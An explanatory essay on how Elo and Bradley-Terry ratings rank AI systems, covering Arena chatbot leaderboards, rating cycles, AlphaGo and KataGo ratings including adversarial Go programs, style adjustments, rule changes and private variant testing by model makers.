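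Measuring deleted votes as a share of all votes also exaggerates how fragile a lead is, because most votes don't involve either of the leading models. Gemini 4 Carbon led the November text list by 7 points and, according to IT之家, had 4,262 votes. If all votes had equal weight, deleting about 100 of its wins would erase the lead. Those wins are about 0.001% of the 9.2 million votes on the list, but more than 2% of the model's own votes.

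Random changes are very unlikely to affect exactly the most influential votes. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted or reversed up to 30 votes at random, the overall order barely changed. A stricter test, which required the lower-ranked model to overtake by more than the margins of error, took 13 times as many changes on average, although several records still failed within the limit of 5% of contests. But margins of error don't protect against someone who adds or removes votes on purpose.

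Deleting a few votes affects claims about progress less than claims about which model is first. Deleting five votes may swap two models that are a point apart, but it can't remove a 150-point lead over last year's model.

### A rating without a ceiling

*Agent Island*, a working paper from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, describes a game in which several AI agents cooperate, compete and try to persuade one another until one wins. The paper makes the familiar argument that pairwise ratings for such a game have no maximum, because a new model can always outperform the current leader.

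The paper rates the models with a Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to contests with more than two players. In 999 games between 49 models, there was no sign of compression at the top of the list. GPT-5.5 had a skill of 5.64, followed by GPT-5.2 with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-Codex with 2.86. If these skills are on the usual natural-logarithm scale, GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2 is about 440 Elo points, or odds of almost 13 to 1.

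But rating gaps can shrink even when every game has a winner. Suppose the two chess engines that drew 90 of their hundred games settled each draw by tossing a coin. The stronger engine would still win 54% of the games and lead by 28 points. The coin tosses would add noise, so confirming the lead would take about ten times as many games.

A new player can be rated far above the old leader only if better play still changes results. In chess, better play changes fewer results as engines stop making losing mistakes. Persuasion games have no known limit of this kind, and a more skilful player might always find a way to exploit the others. But luck and favouritism can also decide these games. In the final round of *Agent Island*, where models vote for the winner, they were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own provider. A preference of that size matters little when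 one finalist is far stronger, but it could decide many games between near-equals.

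## When one number cannot predict who beats whom

Three programs play rock, paper, scissors against each other. One always plays rock, one always plays paper and one always plays scissors. Each wins every game against one rival and loses every game against the other, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same rating and an expected score of 50% in every pairing, although the actual score is always 0% or 100%. This pattern, in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A, is called *intransitivity*.

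Even without such cycles, a single rating per player can fail to predict results, because the gaps between ratings must also add up. Suppose A wins 60% of games against B, and B wins 60% against C. Each result implies a gap of about 70 points, so A should lead C by about 140 points and win 69% of their games. If A actually wins 95%, the order is still A, B, C, but no three ratings can reproduce all three results.

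The fit can even get the order wrong. Suppose each pair plays 100 games. A wins 51 against each of B and C, while B wins 99 against C. A has beaten both opponents, but the fit rates B 120 points above A, because it matches each player's total wins and B has 148 to A's 102. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) proves that Elo ratings fail to recover the correct order in some simple games that have one. The paper's ranking method, which doesn't assume that rating gaps add up, predicted results in real games better.

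### AlphaGo's ratings

The first paper on DeepMind's AlphaGo, Silver (2016), rated programs with BayesElo from a tournament with at most five seconds per move. It anchored the scale to the European champion Fan Hui's rating of 2908 on the Go Ratings list. It also added AlphaGo's ten games against Fan Hui, of which AlphaGo won eight, to the tournament results, ignoring their longer time limits. The version of AlphaGo that ran on many machines had a rating of 3140. Its 232-point lead over Fan Hui predicts a score of 79% against him, close to the actual 80%.

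Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, published ratings for four versions in 2017:

| Version | Results against people | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, 2015 | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1, 2016 | 3739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online, 2017 | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | None reported | 5185 |

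These ratings also came from five-second games and BayesElo. To connect them to the earlier scale, Silver and colleagues anchored AlphaGo Fan and three older programs to their previous ratings. They also included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias". They do not list Master's 60 online wins among the results they used. The ratings above AlphaGo Lee's 3739 therefore depend on games between versions of AlphaGo.

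One of the gaps can be checked. Zero's 327-point lead over Master predicts a score of 87%, and Zero won a separate 100-game match 89–11. That result alone implies a gap of 363 points, give or take about 110. Each side had two hours, and the paper's list of games behind the ratings doesn't include the match, so it seems to be an independent test. (Both AlphaGo papers print the rating formula with powers of e instead of 10, which would make 327 points worth only 69%. But the 2017 paper also equates 200 points with 75%, as on the usual Elo scale.)

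The match confirms the rating gap between two closely related programs, but not Zero's rating lead over people. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) put that lead at over 1,500 points and used it as one measure of DeepMind's achievement. A 1,500-point lead means odds of about 5,600 to 1 in Zero's favor, but the ratings include no game between Zero and a person.

### Games between versions of one program

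Two versions of a Go program, like two related chatbots, share many of their mistakes, so their few differences decide most games between them. Against an unrelated opponent, both versions lose games because of the mistakes they share, and the newer version's improvement matters less.

Training can add to the effect. While training AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind required a new network to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far before using it to generate games. That implies a lead of at least 35 points. A network could pass this test by playing better Go in general or by learning to exploit one of its predecessor's habits. Forty such steps would add up to about 1,400 points, and part of that total might disappear against opponents without those habits.

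Bakshi and colleagues found that chatbot votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley-Terry fit to all Arena votes predicts. Their comparison through shared opponents, described earlier, gave a ratio of 1.28. A laboratory that rated its successive models only against each other would therefore find roughly 30–40% more progress than if it rated them against the whole pool.

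For Go, the evidence is rougher. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, wanted to know how a version of AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, compared with people. It had no recorded games against people, but it did have ratings relative to two older programs, GnuGo and Pachi, whose human ranks were roughly known. They used these programs to estimate its rating on the Go Ratings list:

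| Program used as the link | AlphaZero's estimated rating |
| --- | --- |
| GnuGo | 3174 |
| Pachi, 100,000 simulations per move | 3419 at most |
| Pachi, 10,000 simulations per move | 3813 |

The top human player had 3845 points at the time. Depending on the link, the same program was either around 300th in the world or almost equal to that player. The estimates span 639 points, which corresponds to odds of 40 to 1.

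The main reason is that the rating gaps between the older programs depend on the pool of players. In the table of program results, the weaker version of Pachi led GnuGo by 231 points, which predicts a score of 79%. Their approximate human ranks imply that Pachi should win more than 99% of the time. The gap was smaller among programs than among people, the opposite of what self-play inflation would produce. Subtracting ratings along a chain of programs can therefore overstate or understate the true gap, especially when two adjacent programs in the chain are almost 2,000 points apart.

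### A program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs

Wang and colleagues also produced the clearest known cycle involving a very strong program, KataGo, which was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. They trained an adversary program on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned to lure KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, and then to capture the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

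The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, a setting the paper estimates is far stronger than any person. But a Go novice who co-wrote the paper beat the adversary. The adversary also played over 2,300 games on a public server and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary.

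A score of 97.3% implies a lead of 623 points. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo would have about 4500 points on the Go Ratings list with only 512 search steps. If the adversary played only KataGo, it would therefore be rated above 5100 on that list.

The adversary's effect on KataGo's rating depends on who else the adversary plays. If it plays only KataGo, a Bradley-Terry fit rates it 623 points higher than KataGo and leaves KataGo's rating unchanged. If it also loses to amateurs, whom KataGo beats, the results form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of ratings fits them. The fit then lowers KataGo's rating and raises the amateurs', although neither has changed in strength. If each pair plays the same number of games and the winning side takes 97% of them, all three get the same rating.

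More search raises KataGo's rating a great deal, but most of that gain didn't carry over to games against the adversary. In games between KataGo networks, multiplying the search by 50 added about 834 points. If that rate continued, going from 4,096 search steps to 10 million would add about 1,660 points, and the adversary's expected score would fall from 97% to about 0.3%. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million steps. KataGo ran many searches in parallel, which makes each step slightly less effective.

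KataGo's rating still describes its results against ordinary opponents. Many enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before they did. A rating averages over the opponents in the pool, so it can't reveal a weakness that none of them attack. One of Wang's coauthors, a Go expert, then learned the method from the adversary's games and won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot, and also beat the bot after giving it a nine-stone head start.

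### What later defences achieved

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions that contained the trap. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new network that used only 32 search steps. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against that network when the network used 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, trained new adversaries against later networks and two further defences. One defence alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo and training an adversary. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, to test whether the original type caused the weakness. The next table shows how often adversaries beat each version. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same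 work.

| Version attacked | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 network, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 network, trained on the trap | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 network, trained further | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 network, trained further | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 network, trained further | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
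| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defence in the table failed against some new attack, and these attacks all used variations of the same ring. The table doesn't rank the defences, because the adversaries received different amounts of training. Tseng and colleagues also found a different trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. An adversary using it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 steps, though it did worse when KataGo searched more.

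The nine-round defence also shows how progress within a pool can mislead. After each round, the new version of KataGo usually beat the latest adversary and all the earlier ones, provided it had some search. The new adversaries beat the older versions of KataGo. A rating list of only these players would have shown fairly steady progress on both sides. But a newly trained adversary, using less than 5% of the computation spent on the final KataGo version, won 81% of games against it at 512 search steps. At 4,096 steps it won only 4%, so the defence did make attacks harder.

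### Separating strength from cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by Balduzzi and colleagues, shows how to split a set of results into a part that ratings can express and a cyclic part. The method first converts each pair's result into a rating gap. A player's rating is then the average of its gaps to everyone in the pool, including a gap of zero to itself. Subtracting the differences between these ratings from the original gaps leaves the cyclic part.

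Suppose A wins 70% of games against B, B wins 70% against C, and C wins 55% against A. Their ratings are then 37, 0 and −37.

| Pair | First player's score | Gap from the result | Part due to ratings | Cyclic part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A against B | 70% | 147 | 37 | 110 |
| B against C | 70% | 147 | 37 | 110 |
| A against C | 45% | −35 | 75 | −110 |

A is the strongest on average, but each player also has a 110-point advantage against the next one in the cycle. C's advantage against A is larger than the difference in their ratings, so C is favored to beat A.

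An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit to equal numbers of games puts A 35 points above B instead of 37, because it matches wins rather than average gaps. According to *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026), cycles distort such fits even when every pair plays equally often. Measuring cycles by how far results depart from the fit is therefore also slightly inaccurate.

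Balduzzi and colleagues turned the split into a rating system called multidimensional Elo. In its simplest form, each player has a rating r and two further numbers, x and y:

predicted gap between A and B = rA − rB + (xA × yB − yA × xB)

The last term changes sign when A and B swap places, as a gap must. Rock, paper and scissors get equal ratings, and their x and y values space them evenly around a circle, so the term favours each one over the one it beats. The extra numbers take more results to estimate, and there is no longer a single ranking that predicts every winner.

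In *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), Bertrand and colleagues criticize the first step of multidimensional Elo, which removes a part whose gaps add up before looking for cycles in what remains. If the players have an order but their gaps don't add up, some of that order ends up in the cyclic part. Bertrand and colleagues decompose the results without this step and find at most one ordered component, though there can be many cyclic ones.

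Cycles also make ratings depend on how many players of each type are in the pool. If a second scissors program joins rock, paper and scissors, rock takes first place because it now has two opponents it always beats. Balduzzi and colleagues propose *Nash averaging*, which weights opponents so that adding a copy of a player doesn't change the scores. It finds the mixture of players that no single player can beat on average, then scores everyone against that mixture. Two identical scissors programs split the weight that one had before.

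*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), by Czarnecki and colleagues, describes many games as having few cycles among the weakest and strongest players and many in the middle, where players can have quite different strengths and weaknesses. If height represents strength and width represents the number of ways to play that beat each other in cycles, these games have the shape of a spinning top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found this shape in chess by grouping play into Elo ranges and measuring how the groups performed against each other.

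Wang and colleagues point to their adversary as a counterexample to this otherwise reassuring result for lists of strong engines. KataGo plays far better than people but is still part of a cycle. Both findings can be true if KataGo is well above human players yet far from perfect play, and so not near the narrow top of the game.

### Cycles among chatbots

Arena doesn't need to compare every pair of models because, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out, its ratings assume transitivity. If voters prefer A to B and B to C, the ratings predict that they prefer A to C.

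Cycles could arise even if every voter were consistent. Suppose a third of prompts are about coding, a third about writing and a third about mathematics. From best to worst, the models rank A, B, C for coding, B, C, A for writing and C, A, B for mathematics. A then beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two-thirds of prompts. All three would have the same rating on a combined leaderboard, although separate leaderboards for each subject would show a clear order.

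Random error can also produce apparent cycles. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) looked for cycles in 15,001 Arena votes between 32 models, leaving out ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The 74 remaining pairs had about 200 votes each, so a pair that really splits 52–48 would show the wrong winner more than a quarter of the time. To allow for this, the paper compared the actual votes with 2,000 artificial sets generated from a fitted Bradley-Terry model, which has no real cycles. It cautions that mixing prompts and voters can create cyclic patterns, and that the results depend on which pairs the site matched.

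*Ranking Unraveled* (2024) took every group of three models in which the first beat the second and the second beat the third, and checked whether the final ranking kept that order. In Arena data, the Bradley-Terry ranking did so in 77% of cases and the Elo ranking in 68%. Not all of the other 23% under Bradley-Terry are cycles, in which the third model beats the first. Some probably come from close pairs with few votes, and others could come from models that have a consistent order but where the gap between the first and third isn't the sum of the other two gaps.

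AI judges can be inconsistent too. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cases where a judge preferred A to B and B to C, but not A to C. *ELSPR* (2025) notes that six sets of instructions for the judge brought only limited improvement. This inconsistency is another reason to be careful with tests that compare every model with one common opponent. The first paper instead recommends tournaments with many opponents, which reduce the effect of any one unusual matchup.

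Defenders of a single rating can similarly argue that differences between predicted and actual results average out on Arena. If a model typically does 30 points better or worse than its rating predicts against each opponent, at random, these differences would move its rating by only about 3 points when averaged over 100 opponents. The close fit that Bakshi and colleagues found for unrelated models supports this view, and correcting for related models barely changed the leaderboard's order.

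The averaging reduces error in a model's overall rating much more than in predictions for a particular pair. Errors for individual pairs can also cancel out, leaving a slope close to 1 across many pairs. The results only cover models that were in the pool. Researchers found KataGo's weakness only after training an opponent to find it, whereas Arena's votes compare general-purpose chatbots, which developers don't normally train to beat one particular rival.

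## How judges, prompts and platform rules move chatbot ratings

A model's Arena rating can change even when the model doesn't, because the voters, their prompts and the rules for counting votes all change.

### Voters who reject more answers

Users often complain that a chatbot has got worse. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested whether the users had changed instead. They used the 1,260,967 votes in Arena's public record from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were frozen. For each of the 2,231 pairs of models, they measured how voters' verdicts changed over time.

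| Verdict on the same frozen pair | Average share | Change per month, whole period | Change per month, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Both are bad" | 17.1% | +1.71 points | +1.91 points |
| One answer wins | 63.9% | −1.62 points | −1.96 points |
| Tie | 19.0% | −0.09 points | +0.05 points |
| Stronger model's share of decisive votes | 66.7% | +0.13 points | 0.00 points |

The points in the table are percentage points. Voters increasingly rejected both answers, but when they chose one, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the 2024 data as at the start. In all fourteen model pairs with at least 50 votes both in mid-2023 and in 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

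Harder prompts don't seem to explain the rise, which was still 1.57 points a month after Chen and colleagues adjusted for the prompts' language, length, subject and difficulty, and 1.30 points on easy English prompts. It was 1.16 points for models whose answers stayed about the same length, a rough sign that companies hadn't changed how they ran these supposedly frozen models. Changes to the website didn't explain the rise either. Across 28 versions of the analysis, the estimates ranged from 0.97 to 2.61 points a month.

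The same voters also became harsher. Among the 24,508 voters whom Chen and colleagues could follow for at least a month, the share of "both are bad" votes on a given pair rose by 1.90 percentage points a month. When they compared only votes by the same voter on the same pair, more than a month apart, the rise was 2.30 points, though this estimate uses only 11,642 votes. Voters are identified by network address, so some may be households or offices.

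Voters who joined later were also harsher from the start. With each later month of arrival, a voter's first recorded vote was 1.25 points more likely to reject both answers. Since these people had no earlier votes on record, they probably acquired their higher standards elsewhere. Voters were no harsher after seeing a strong model in the previous contest, which suggests that standards rise slowly with experience. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether people demanded better answers or had become better at spotting flaws.

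Models improved fast enough to offset the change. The average rating of the models in each month's contests rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024, so a typical model from the last month would have an expected score of about 78% against one from the first. Yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of contests in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, so the rejection rate alone would not have shown this progress.

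Chen and colleagues also showed how to correct the rate of "both are bad" votes. For each of 18 frozen models with at least 10,000 votes, they estimated the monthly rise in such votes from pairs that did not include the model, and subtracted that rise from the model's own figures. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Before the correction, 17 of the 18 models seemed to be getting significantly worse; afterwards, only three did. Frozen models can therefore serve as a reference for absolute judgments as well as for ratings.

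### How far this supports relative ratings

The study is good evidence for Arena's decision to ask voters which answer is better instead of asking for a score out of ten. Voters have to score an answer against a standard in their heads, and that standard rose. They don't need this standard to choose between two answers on the screen.

The evidence for stability mostly covers seven months of 2024, when voters cast 92% of the votes. In 2023, the stronger model's share of decisive votes first fell by as much as 9.4 percentage points, then settled 4 to 6 points below its May level. A fall from 72% to 67%, for example, would shrink the gap implied by decisive votes from 164 Elo points to 123. Those early months had few votes and few models, so the drop may be weak evidence about voters in general.

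Even for 2024, the stronger model's share could have risen or fallen by up to 1.9 percentage points within the margin of error, which is about 15 Elo points for a typical pair. The share is also an average over many pairs, so some stronger models may have gained while others lost.

The rise in "both are bad" votes can also shrink rating gaps, just as ties do, because Chen and colleagues count each one as half a win for each model in their own ratings. Suppose the stronger model wins 66.5% of decisive votes, and the share of decisive votes falls from 70% to 56%, roughly the decline in 2024. The stronger model's score then falls from 61.6% to 59.2%, and its lead from 82 points to 65, although it still wins the same share of decisive votes. The lead would shrink less in ratings fitted to the whole record, which includes older votes.

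Nobody has published a comparable test for the years after August 2024. Since then Arena has changed its website, its sources of votes and its default rating method, and the models have become much stronger. Voters may now find it harder to tell which of two answers is better, even if they could do so reliably in 2024.

### Prompts and earlier turns

Arena's users write the prompts as well as judging the responses. In the summer of 2025, LMArena classified 37% of prompts as hard and 26% as coding. Both shares had risen substantially, but part of the rise in hard prompts may come from how LMArena labelled them.

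LMArena had replaced the AI model that labels prompts by category. On a small set of test prompts, the old labeller identified 49% of the hard ones and the new labeller identified 60%. After allowing for prompts that each wrongly labelled as hard, the new labeller would label about 20% more prompts as hard than the old one, given the same user prompts. It would label about half as many as testing whether a model follows instructions. LMArena attributes most of the apparent decline in that category to the new labeller.

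In October 2025, Arena also narrowed its coding label to exclude prompts that merely looked like code, such as text with formatting symbols, and applied the new rule to old votes too. A model's coding rating could therefore change without any new votes.

The conversation before a prompt can matter as much as the prompt. On 27 May 2025, LMArena launched a new version of its site that let people continue a conversation after voting. When they do, the site picks two new models and gives both of them the answer that won the previous round. If the voter chose a tie or "both are bad", each new model receives the previous answer from its own side of the screen. About 70% of votes came from first rounds, and the longest session in the data had 118 rounds.

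Counting the later rounds lowered the ratings of all the Gemini models and of OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, although none of the models had changed. If a model's rating is 30 points lower in later rounds, and those rounds supply 30% of the votes, its overall rating falls by about 9 points.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the second round than in the first, and LMArena traced part of the drop to which model had written the earlier answer. The drop was much smaller when the previous winner was also a Gemini model, which suggests that Gemini models do better when they continue from one another's answers. The results for OpenAI's models were mixed, so this isn't a general rule. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds, perhaps because it handles long conversations well.

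That last possibility makes it hard to say which rating is right. The later rounds measure something useful if people hold long conversations with chatbots. But in ordinary use, one model usually writes all the replies, so a model that does badly when continuing from a competitor's answer may still do well when continuing from its own.

### Length, formatting and tone

Voters tend to prefer longer answers with more formatting. A company can therefore raise a model's rating by making its answers longer, even if they contain no better information. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that ran Arena at the time, describes a way to separate this effect from the rest of a model's rating.

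The Bradley-Terry fit is a logistic regression, so the method just adds columns to it. For length, the new column contains

length difference = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

rescaled so that different features are comparable. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. An answer of 520 words against one of 500 gives 0.02, while 40 words against 20 gives 0.33, although the difference is 20 words both times. (LMSYS actually counts tokens, the word fragments that models process.) The fit then becomes

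ln(odds that A wins) = (rating of A − rating of B) / 174 + c × length difference

plus similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. The coefficient c is the same for all models, and the fit finds it together with the ratings. Votes between a long answer and a short one thus help to determine the effect of length, and the ratings account for what length can't explain.

LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS divided the differences by their standard deviation, as is usual, an answer longer by one standard deviation gains 43 Elo points (0.249 × 174). It would then beat an answer from an otherwise equal model about 56% of the time.

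The adjustment lowered GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, and raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th. On hard prompts, it moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd place into a tie for 1st.

*Polyrating* (Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev, 2024) estimated that the actual difference in length between two answers changed the rating gap by about 41 points, on average over Arena votes. For comparison, it put the gap between the first and tenth models on Arena at 50 points. However, the paper's formula uses powers of e where the Elo scale uses powers of 10. If the calculations also used powers of e, the 41 points are only about 18 Elo points.

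Voters also preferred readable answers and disliked formal ones, though these effects were smaller. AI judges preferred longer answers more strongly than people did, an effect worth 48 points on the same scale.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* extended the adjustment to emojis and tone. An AI model sorted answers into five groups, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, although the models that wrote them may also have been better in other ways. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

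The coefficient for length in that analysis was 0.238, almost the same as eight months earlier, and LMArena later found that the style coefficients stayed fairly stable over time. Voters' preference for long answers therefore seems to have changed much less than their willingness to call both answers bad.

The style-adjusted list became the default in May 2025. A model that gave unusually long answers could have lost dozens of points in the switch without changing. But in August 2025, Arena went back to unadjusted ratings for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently and it wanted to study the effect first.

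The adjusted rating may also be inaccurate, because adjusting for length may remove some real merit. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer than one that gives only the result, and it may also be better. The regression can't separate the effect of the length from the effect of the explanation. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and hoped to run randomized trials, which might show voters a long and a short version of an answer with the same content.

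### Changes to the rules

Arena has published a log of its changes since July 2025. The table lists some that affected which votes count or how they count.

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 14 July 2025 | Arena limits how often very common prompts count, which removes about 10% of votes. It also strengthens its filter for prompts that try to reveal a model's identity, which affects under 4%. |
| 23 July 2025 | Arena gives less weight to votes from common pairings. |
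| 8 September 2025 | Arena drops mistaken requests for images from the text list. |
| 17 September 2025 | Arena drops votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. |
| 13 January 2026 | Arena applies its filters more consistently across all votes. |
| 12 May 2026 | Arena starts counting votes from ordinary chats that it has converted into contests, and adds two corrections for bias. |

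Most of these changes probably made the ratings better. A prompt that thousands of people copy from the same web page shouldn't count thousands of times, and random clicks provide no information about the models. But filters affect some models more than others. A model that is unusually good at one popular riddle, for example, loses points when Arena limits how often that riddle counts.

Arena said the January 2026 change barely affected the rankings but warned that scores based on few votes could move more. It did not report the size of the effect for most of the other changes, so outsiders can't simply subtract those effects from a model's rating history.

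A new source of votes can bring new biases. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of its ordinary chats into contests between two randomly chosen models. Voters in these contests favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier part of the chat. In May, Arena added a term for each bias to its regression, much like the terms for style.

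The position of an answer had less effect in ordinary contests, where Dekoninck and colleagues had estimated it at just 2.7 points, with a margin of error of 2.4. This may be because people who came to Arena to compare models read both answers, while someone in the middle of a chat may read the first and move on. A bias towards the left mostly adds noise if each model appears equally often on either side. The company bias is more serious because it helps the companies whose models people already chat with.

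Arena also added the converted votes from March to May gradually over the following month, so some models' ratings could shift in June because of votes cast in April.

### Private tests and the best of many variants

Companies can also influence their ratings by choosing which model to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined about two million Arena contests involving 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025, and found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions under false names. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released Llama 4. According to The Decoder, Google tested 10 and Amazon 7 between January and March 2025. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on Arena.

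A company that tests many versions can pick the one with the highest score, and part of that score will be luck. Arena's reply to the paper gives an example of this luck, in which the researchers submitted the same model twice and it scored 1069 and 1054, with margins of error of around 20 points or more.

The size of the effect depends on the number of versions and votes. Suppose a company tests several equally good versions, each with 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, and 35% of the votes are ties. Each rating will typically be off by about 5 points. On average, the top scorer among 10 versions will be rated about 8 points too high, the top scorer among 27 about 10, and the top scorer among 50 about 11 or 12. With only 1,000 votes each, the top scorer among 27 will be rated about 18 points too high.

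Arena calculated an advantage of about 11 points for 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with this estimate. It rejected a figure of over 100 points, which it said came from a simulation with an arbitrarily chosen spread between versions. It added that the advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. A model that gained 11 points by luck from 3,000 votes would keep only about 1 of them after 27,000 more votes.

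In a statement that the programmer Simon Willison quotes and calls disappointing, Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. This rule stops a company from releasing one version and advertising another's score. But the company can still use its private scores to choose which version to release.

New votes correct for luck but not for a model's particular appeal to Arena's voters. If the 27 versions really differ, the winner will often have a style or tone that voters like, and this advantage will last. Arena considers this a benefit because it helps companies find the models people prefer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* calls it overfitting, meaning that a model improves on the test but not on much else.

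Llama 4 Maverick is the best-known case. According to The Decoder, Meta acknowledged that the version it had entered was a chatbot optimized for Arena. The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it. Voters did prefer the optimized version's answers, but its high score was a poor guide to the model people could download.

### Who gets the votes

Companies also learn from the conversations. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that Google received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its data, not about 9%. The paper's two open groups add up to 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models to call open.

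"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes an experiment in which a model was trained on different amounts of Arena data. When the share of Arena data in the training mix rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of prompts with an AI judge. That is a gain of about 200 Elo points against the same opponent. Arena replied that Arena-Hard has no human voters, so the experiment doesn't show a similar gain on Arena itself. The result does show that a model can learn a good deal about the kinds of prompts Arena's users write.

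Arena also showed some models more often than others. On some days, one company's models had a sampling rate of up to 34%, about ten times the highest rate for a research institute such as Allen AI. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Appearing more often gives a model a more precise rating and its maker more data, but it doesn't directly raise the rating.

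Removing old models can also distort ratings. The paper found that 205 of the 243 models had stopped appearing in contests, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. About 64% of the models Arena had removed without notice were open models.

A retired model's votes all come from the prompts and voters of its own time. Suppose an old model is good at everyday questions and poor at coding, and Arena removes it before coding prompts become common. It keeps a rating that mostly reflects everyday questions, while a similar model that stays on the site loses points. The fit treats the two ratings as comparable, although the models were tested on different mixes of prompts.

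Arena adopted some of the paper's recommendations but not others. In its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. If people voted on a model before its release, Arena also labels its score "preliminary" until the model gets enough new votes. In its first reply, Arena had planned such a label only for companies that tested more than 10 versions at once.

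The policy still lets companies test as many private versions as Arena has room for, whereas the paper suggested a limit such as three at a time. Companies can still withdraw a private version, and Arena still doesn't publish its score. Companies also still receive conversation data from these tests. However, a company that offers a model early on Arena must now confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If it releases a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the released version. This rule addresses the kind of mismatch that occurred with Maverick.

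A 10-point gain from luck in private testing hardly matters when measuring progress over several years, but it can decide which model ranks first.

### Preference and capability

Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer, and the most capable model doesn't always write the preferred answer. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first on its overall index of model ability. The same model was seventh on Arena's text list for the week ending 22 November. It had 1503 points, 24 fewer than Gemini 4 Carbon, according to IT之家.

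Fable was rated about 24 ± 13 points below Carbon, based on margins of error of 9 points for Fable and 10 for Carbon, so luck doesn't easily explain the gap. But the gap was small in practice. Fable's expected score against Carbon was 47%, which is much better than its seventh place suggests.

Fable ranked first on Arena's lists for front-end coding and AI agents, so the platform as a whole does not favour the other models. The agent list compares each model with a set of reference models. Fable scored 27.4% on it, Claude Opus 5.5 came second with 19.1%, and Gemini 4 Neon, which was ten points ahead of Fable in text, scored 18.3%.

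Everyday prompts probably do little to reveal the strongest model's abilities, so a warmer tone or a shorter answer can decide the vote.

A capability index also reflects its makers' choices about which tests to include and how much each one counts, so a model can lead one index and trail on another. The tests may miss things that matter to users, such as whether an explanation is clear or an answer is pleasant to read. For someone who wants a chatbot for everyday conversation, the votes may be the better guide. An employer who wants an agent to work unsupervised for several hours has more reason to look at the results of such work.

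## Comparing rating gains made in different periods

Vicuna 13B led Arena's first list in May 2023 with a rating of 1169, and Gemini 4 Carbon led the list of 22 November 2026 with 1527. The 358-point difference would give Gemini an expected score of 89% against Vicuna if the two ratings were comparable. Both are on the Elo scale and come from the same site, but they were calculated separately, and nothing keeps the two calculations on a common baseline.

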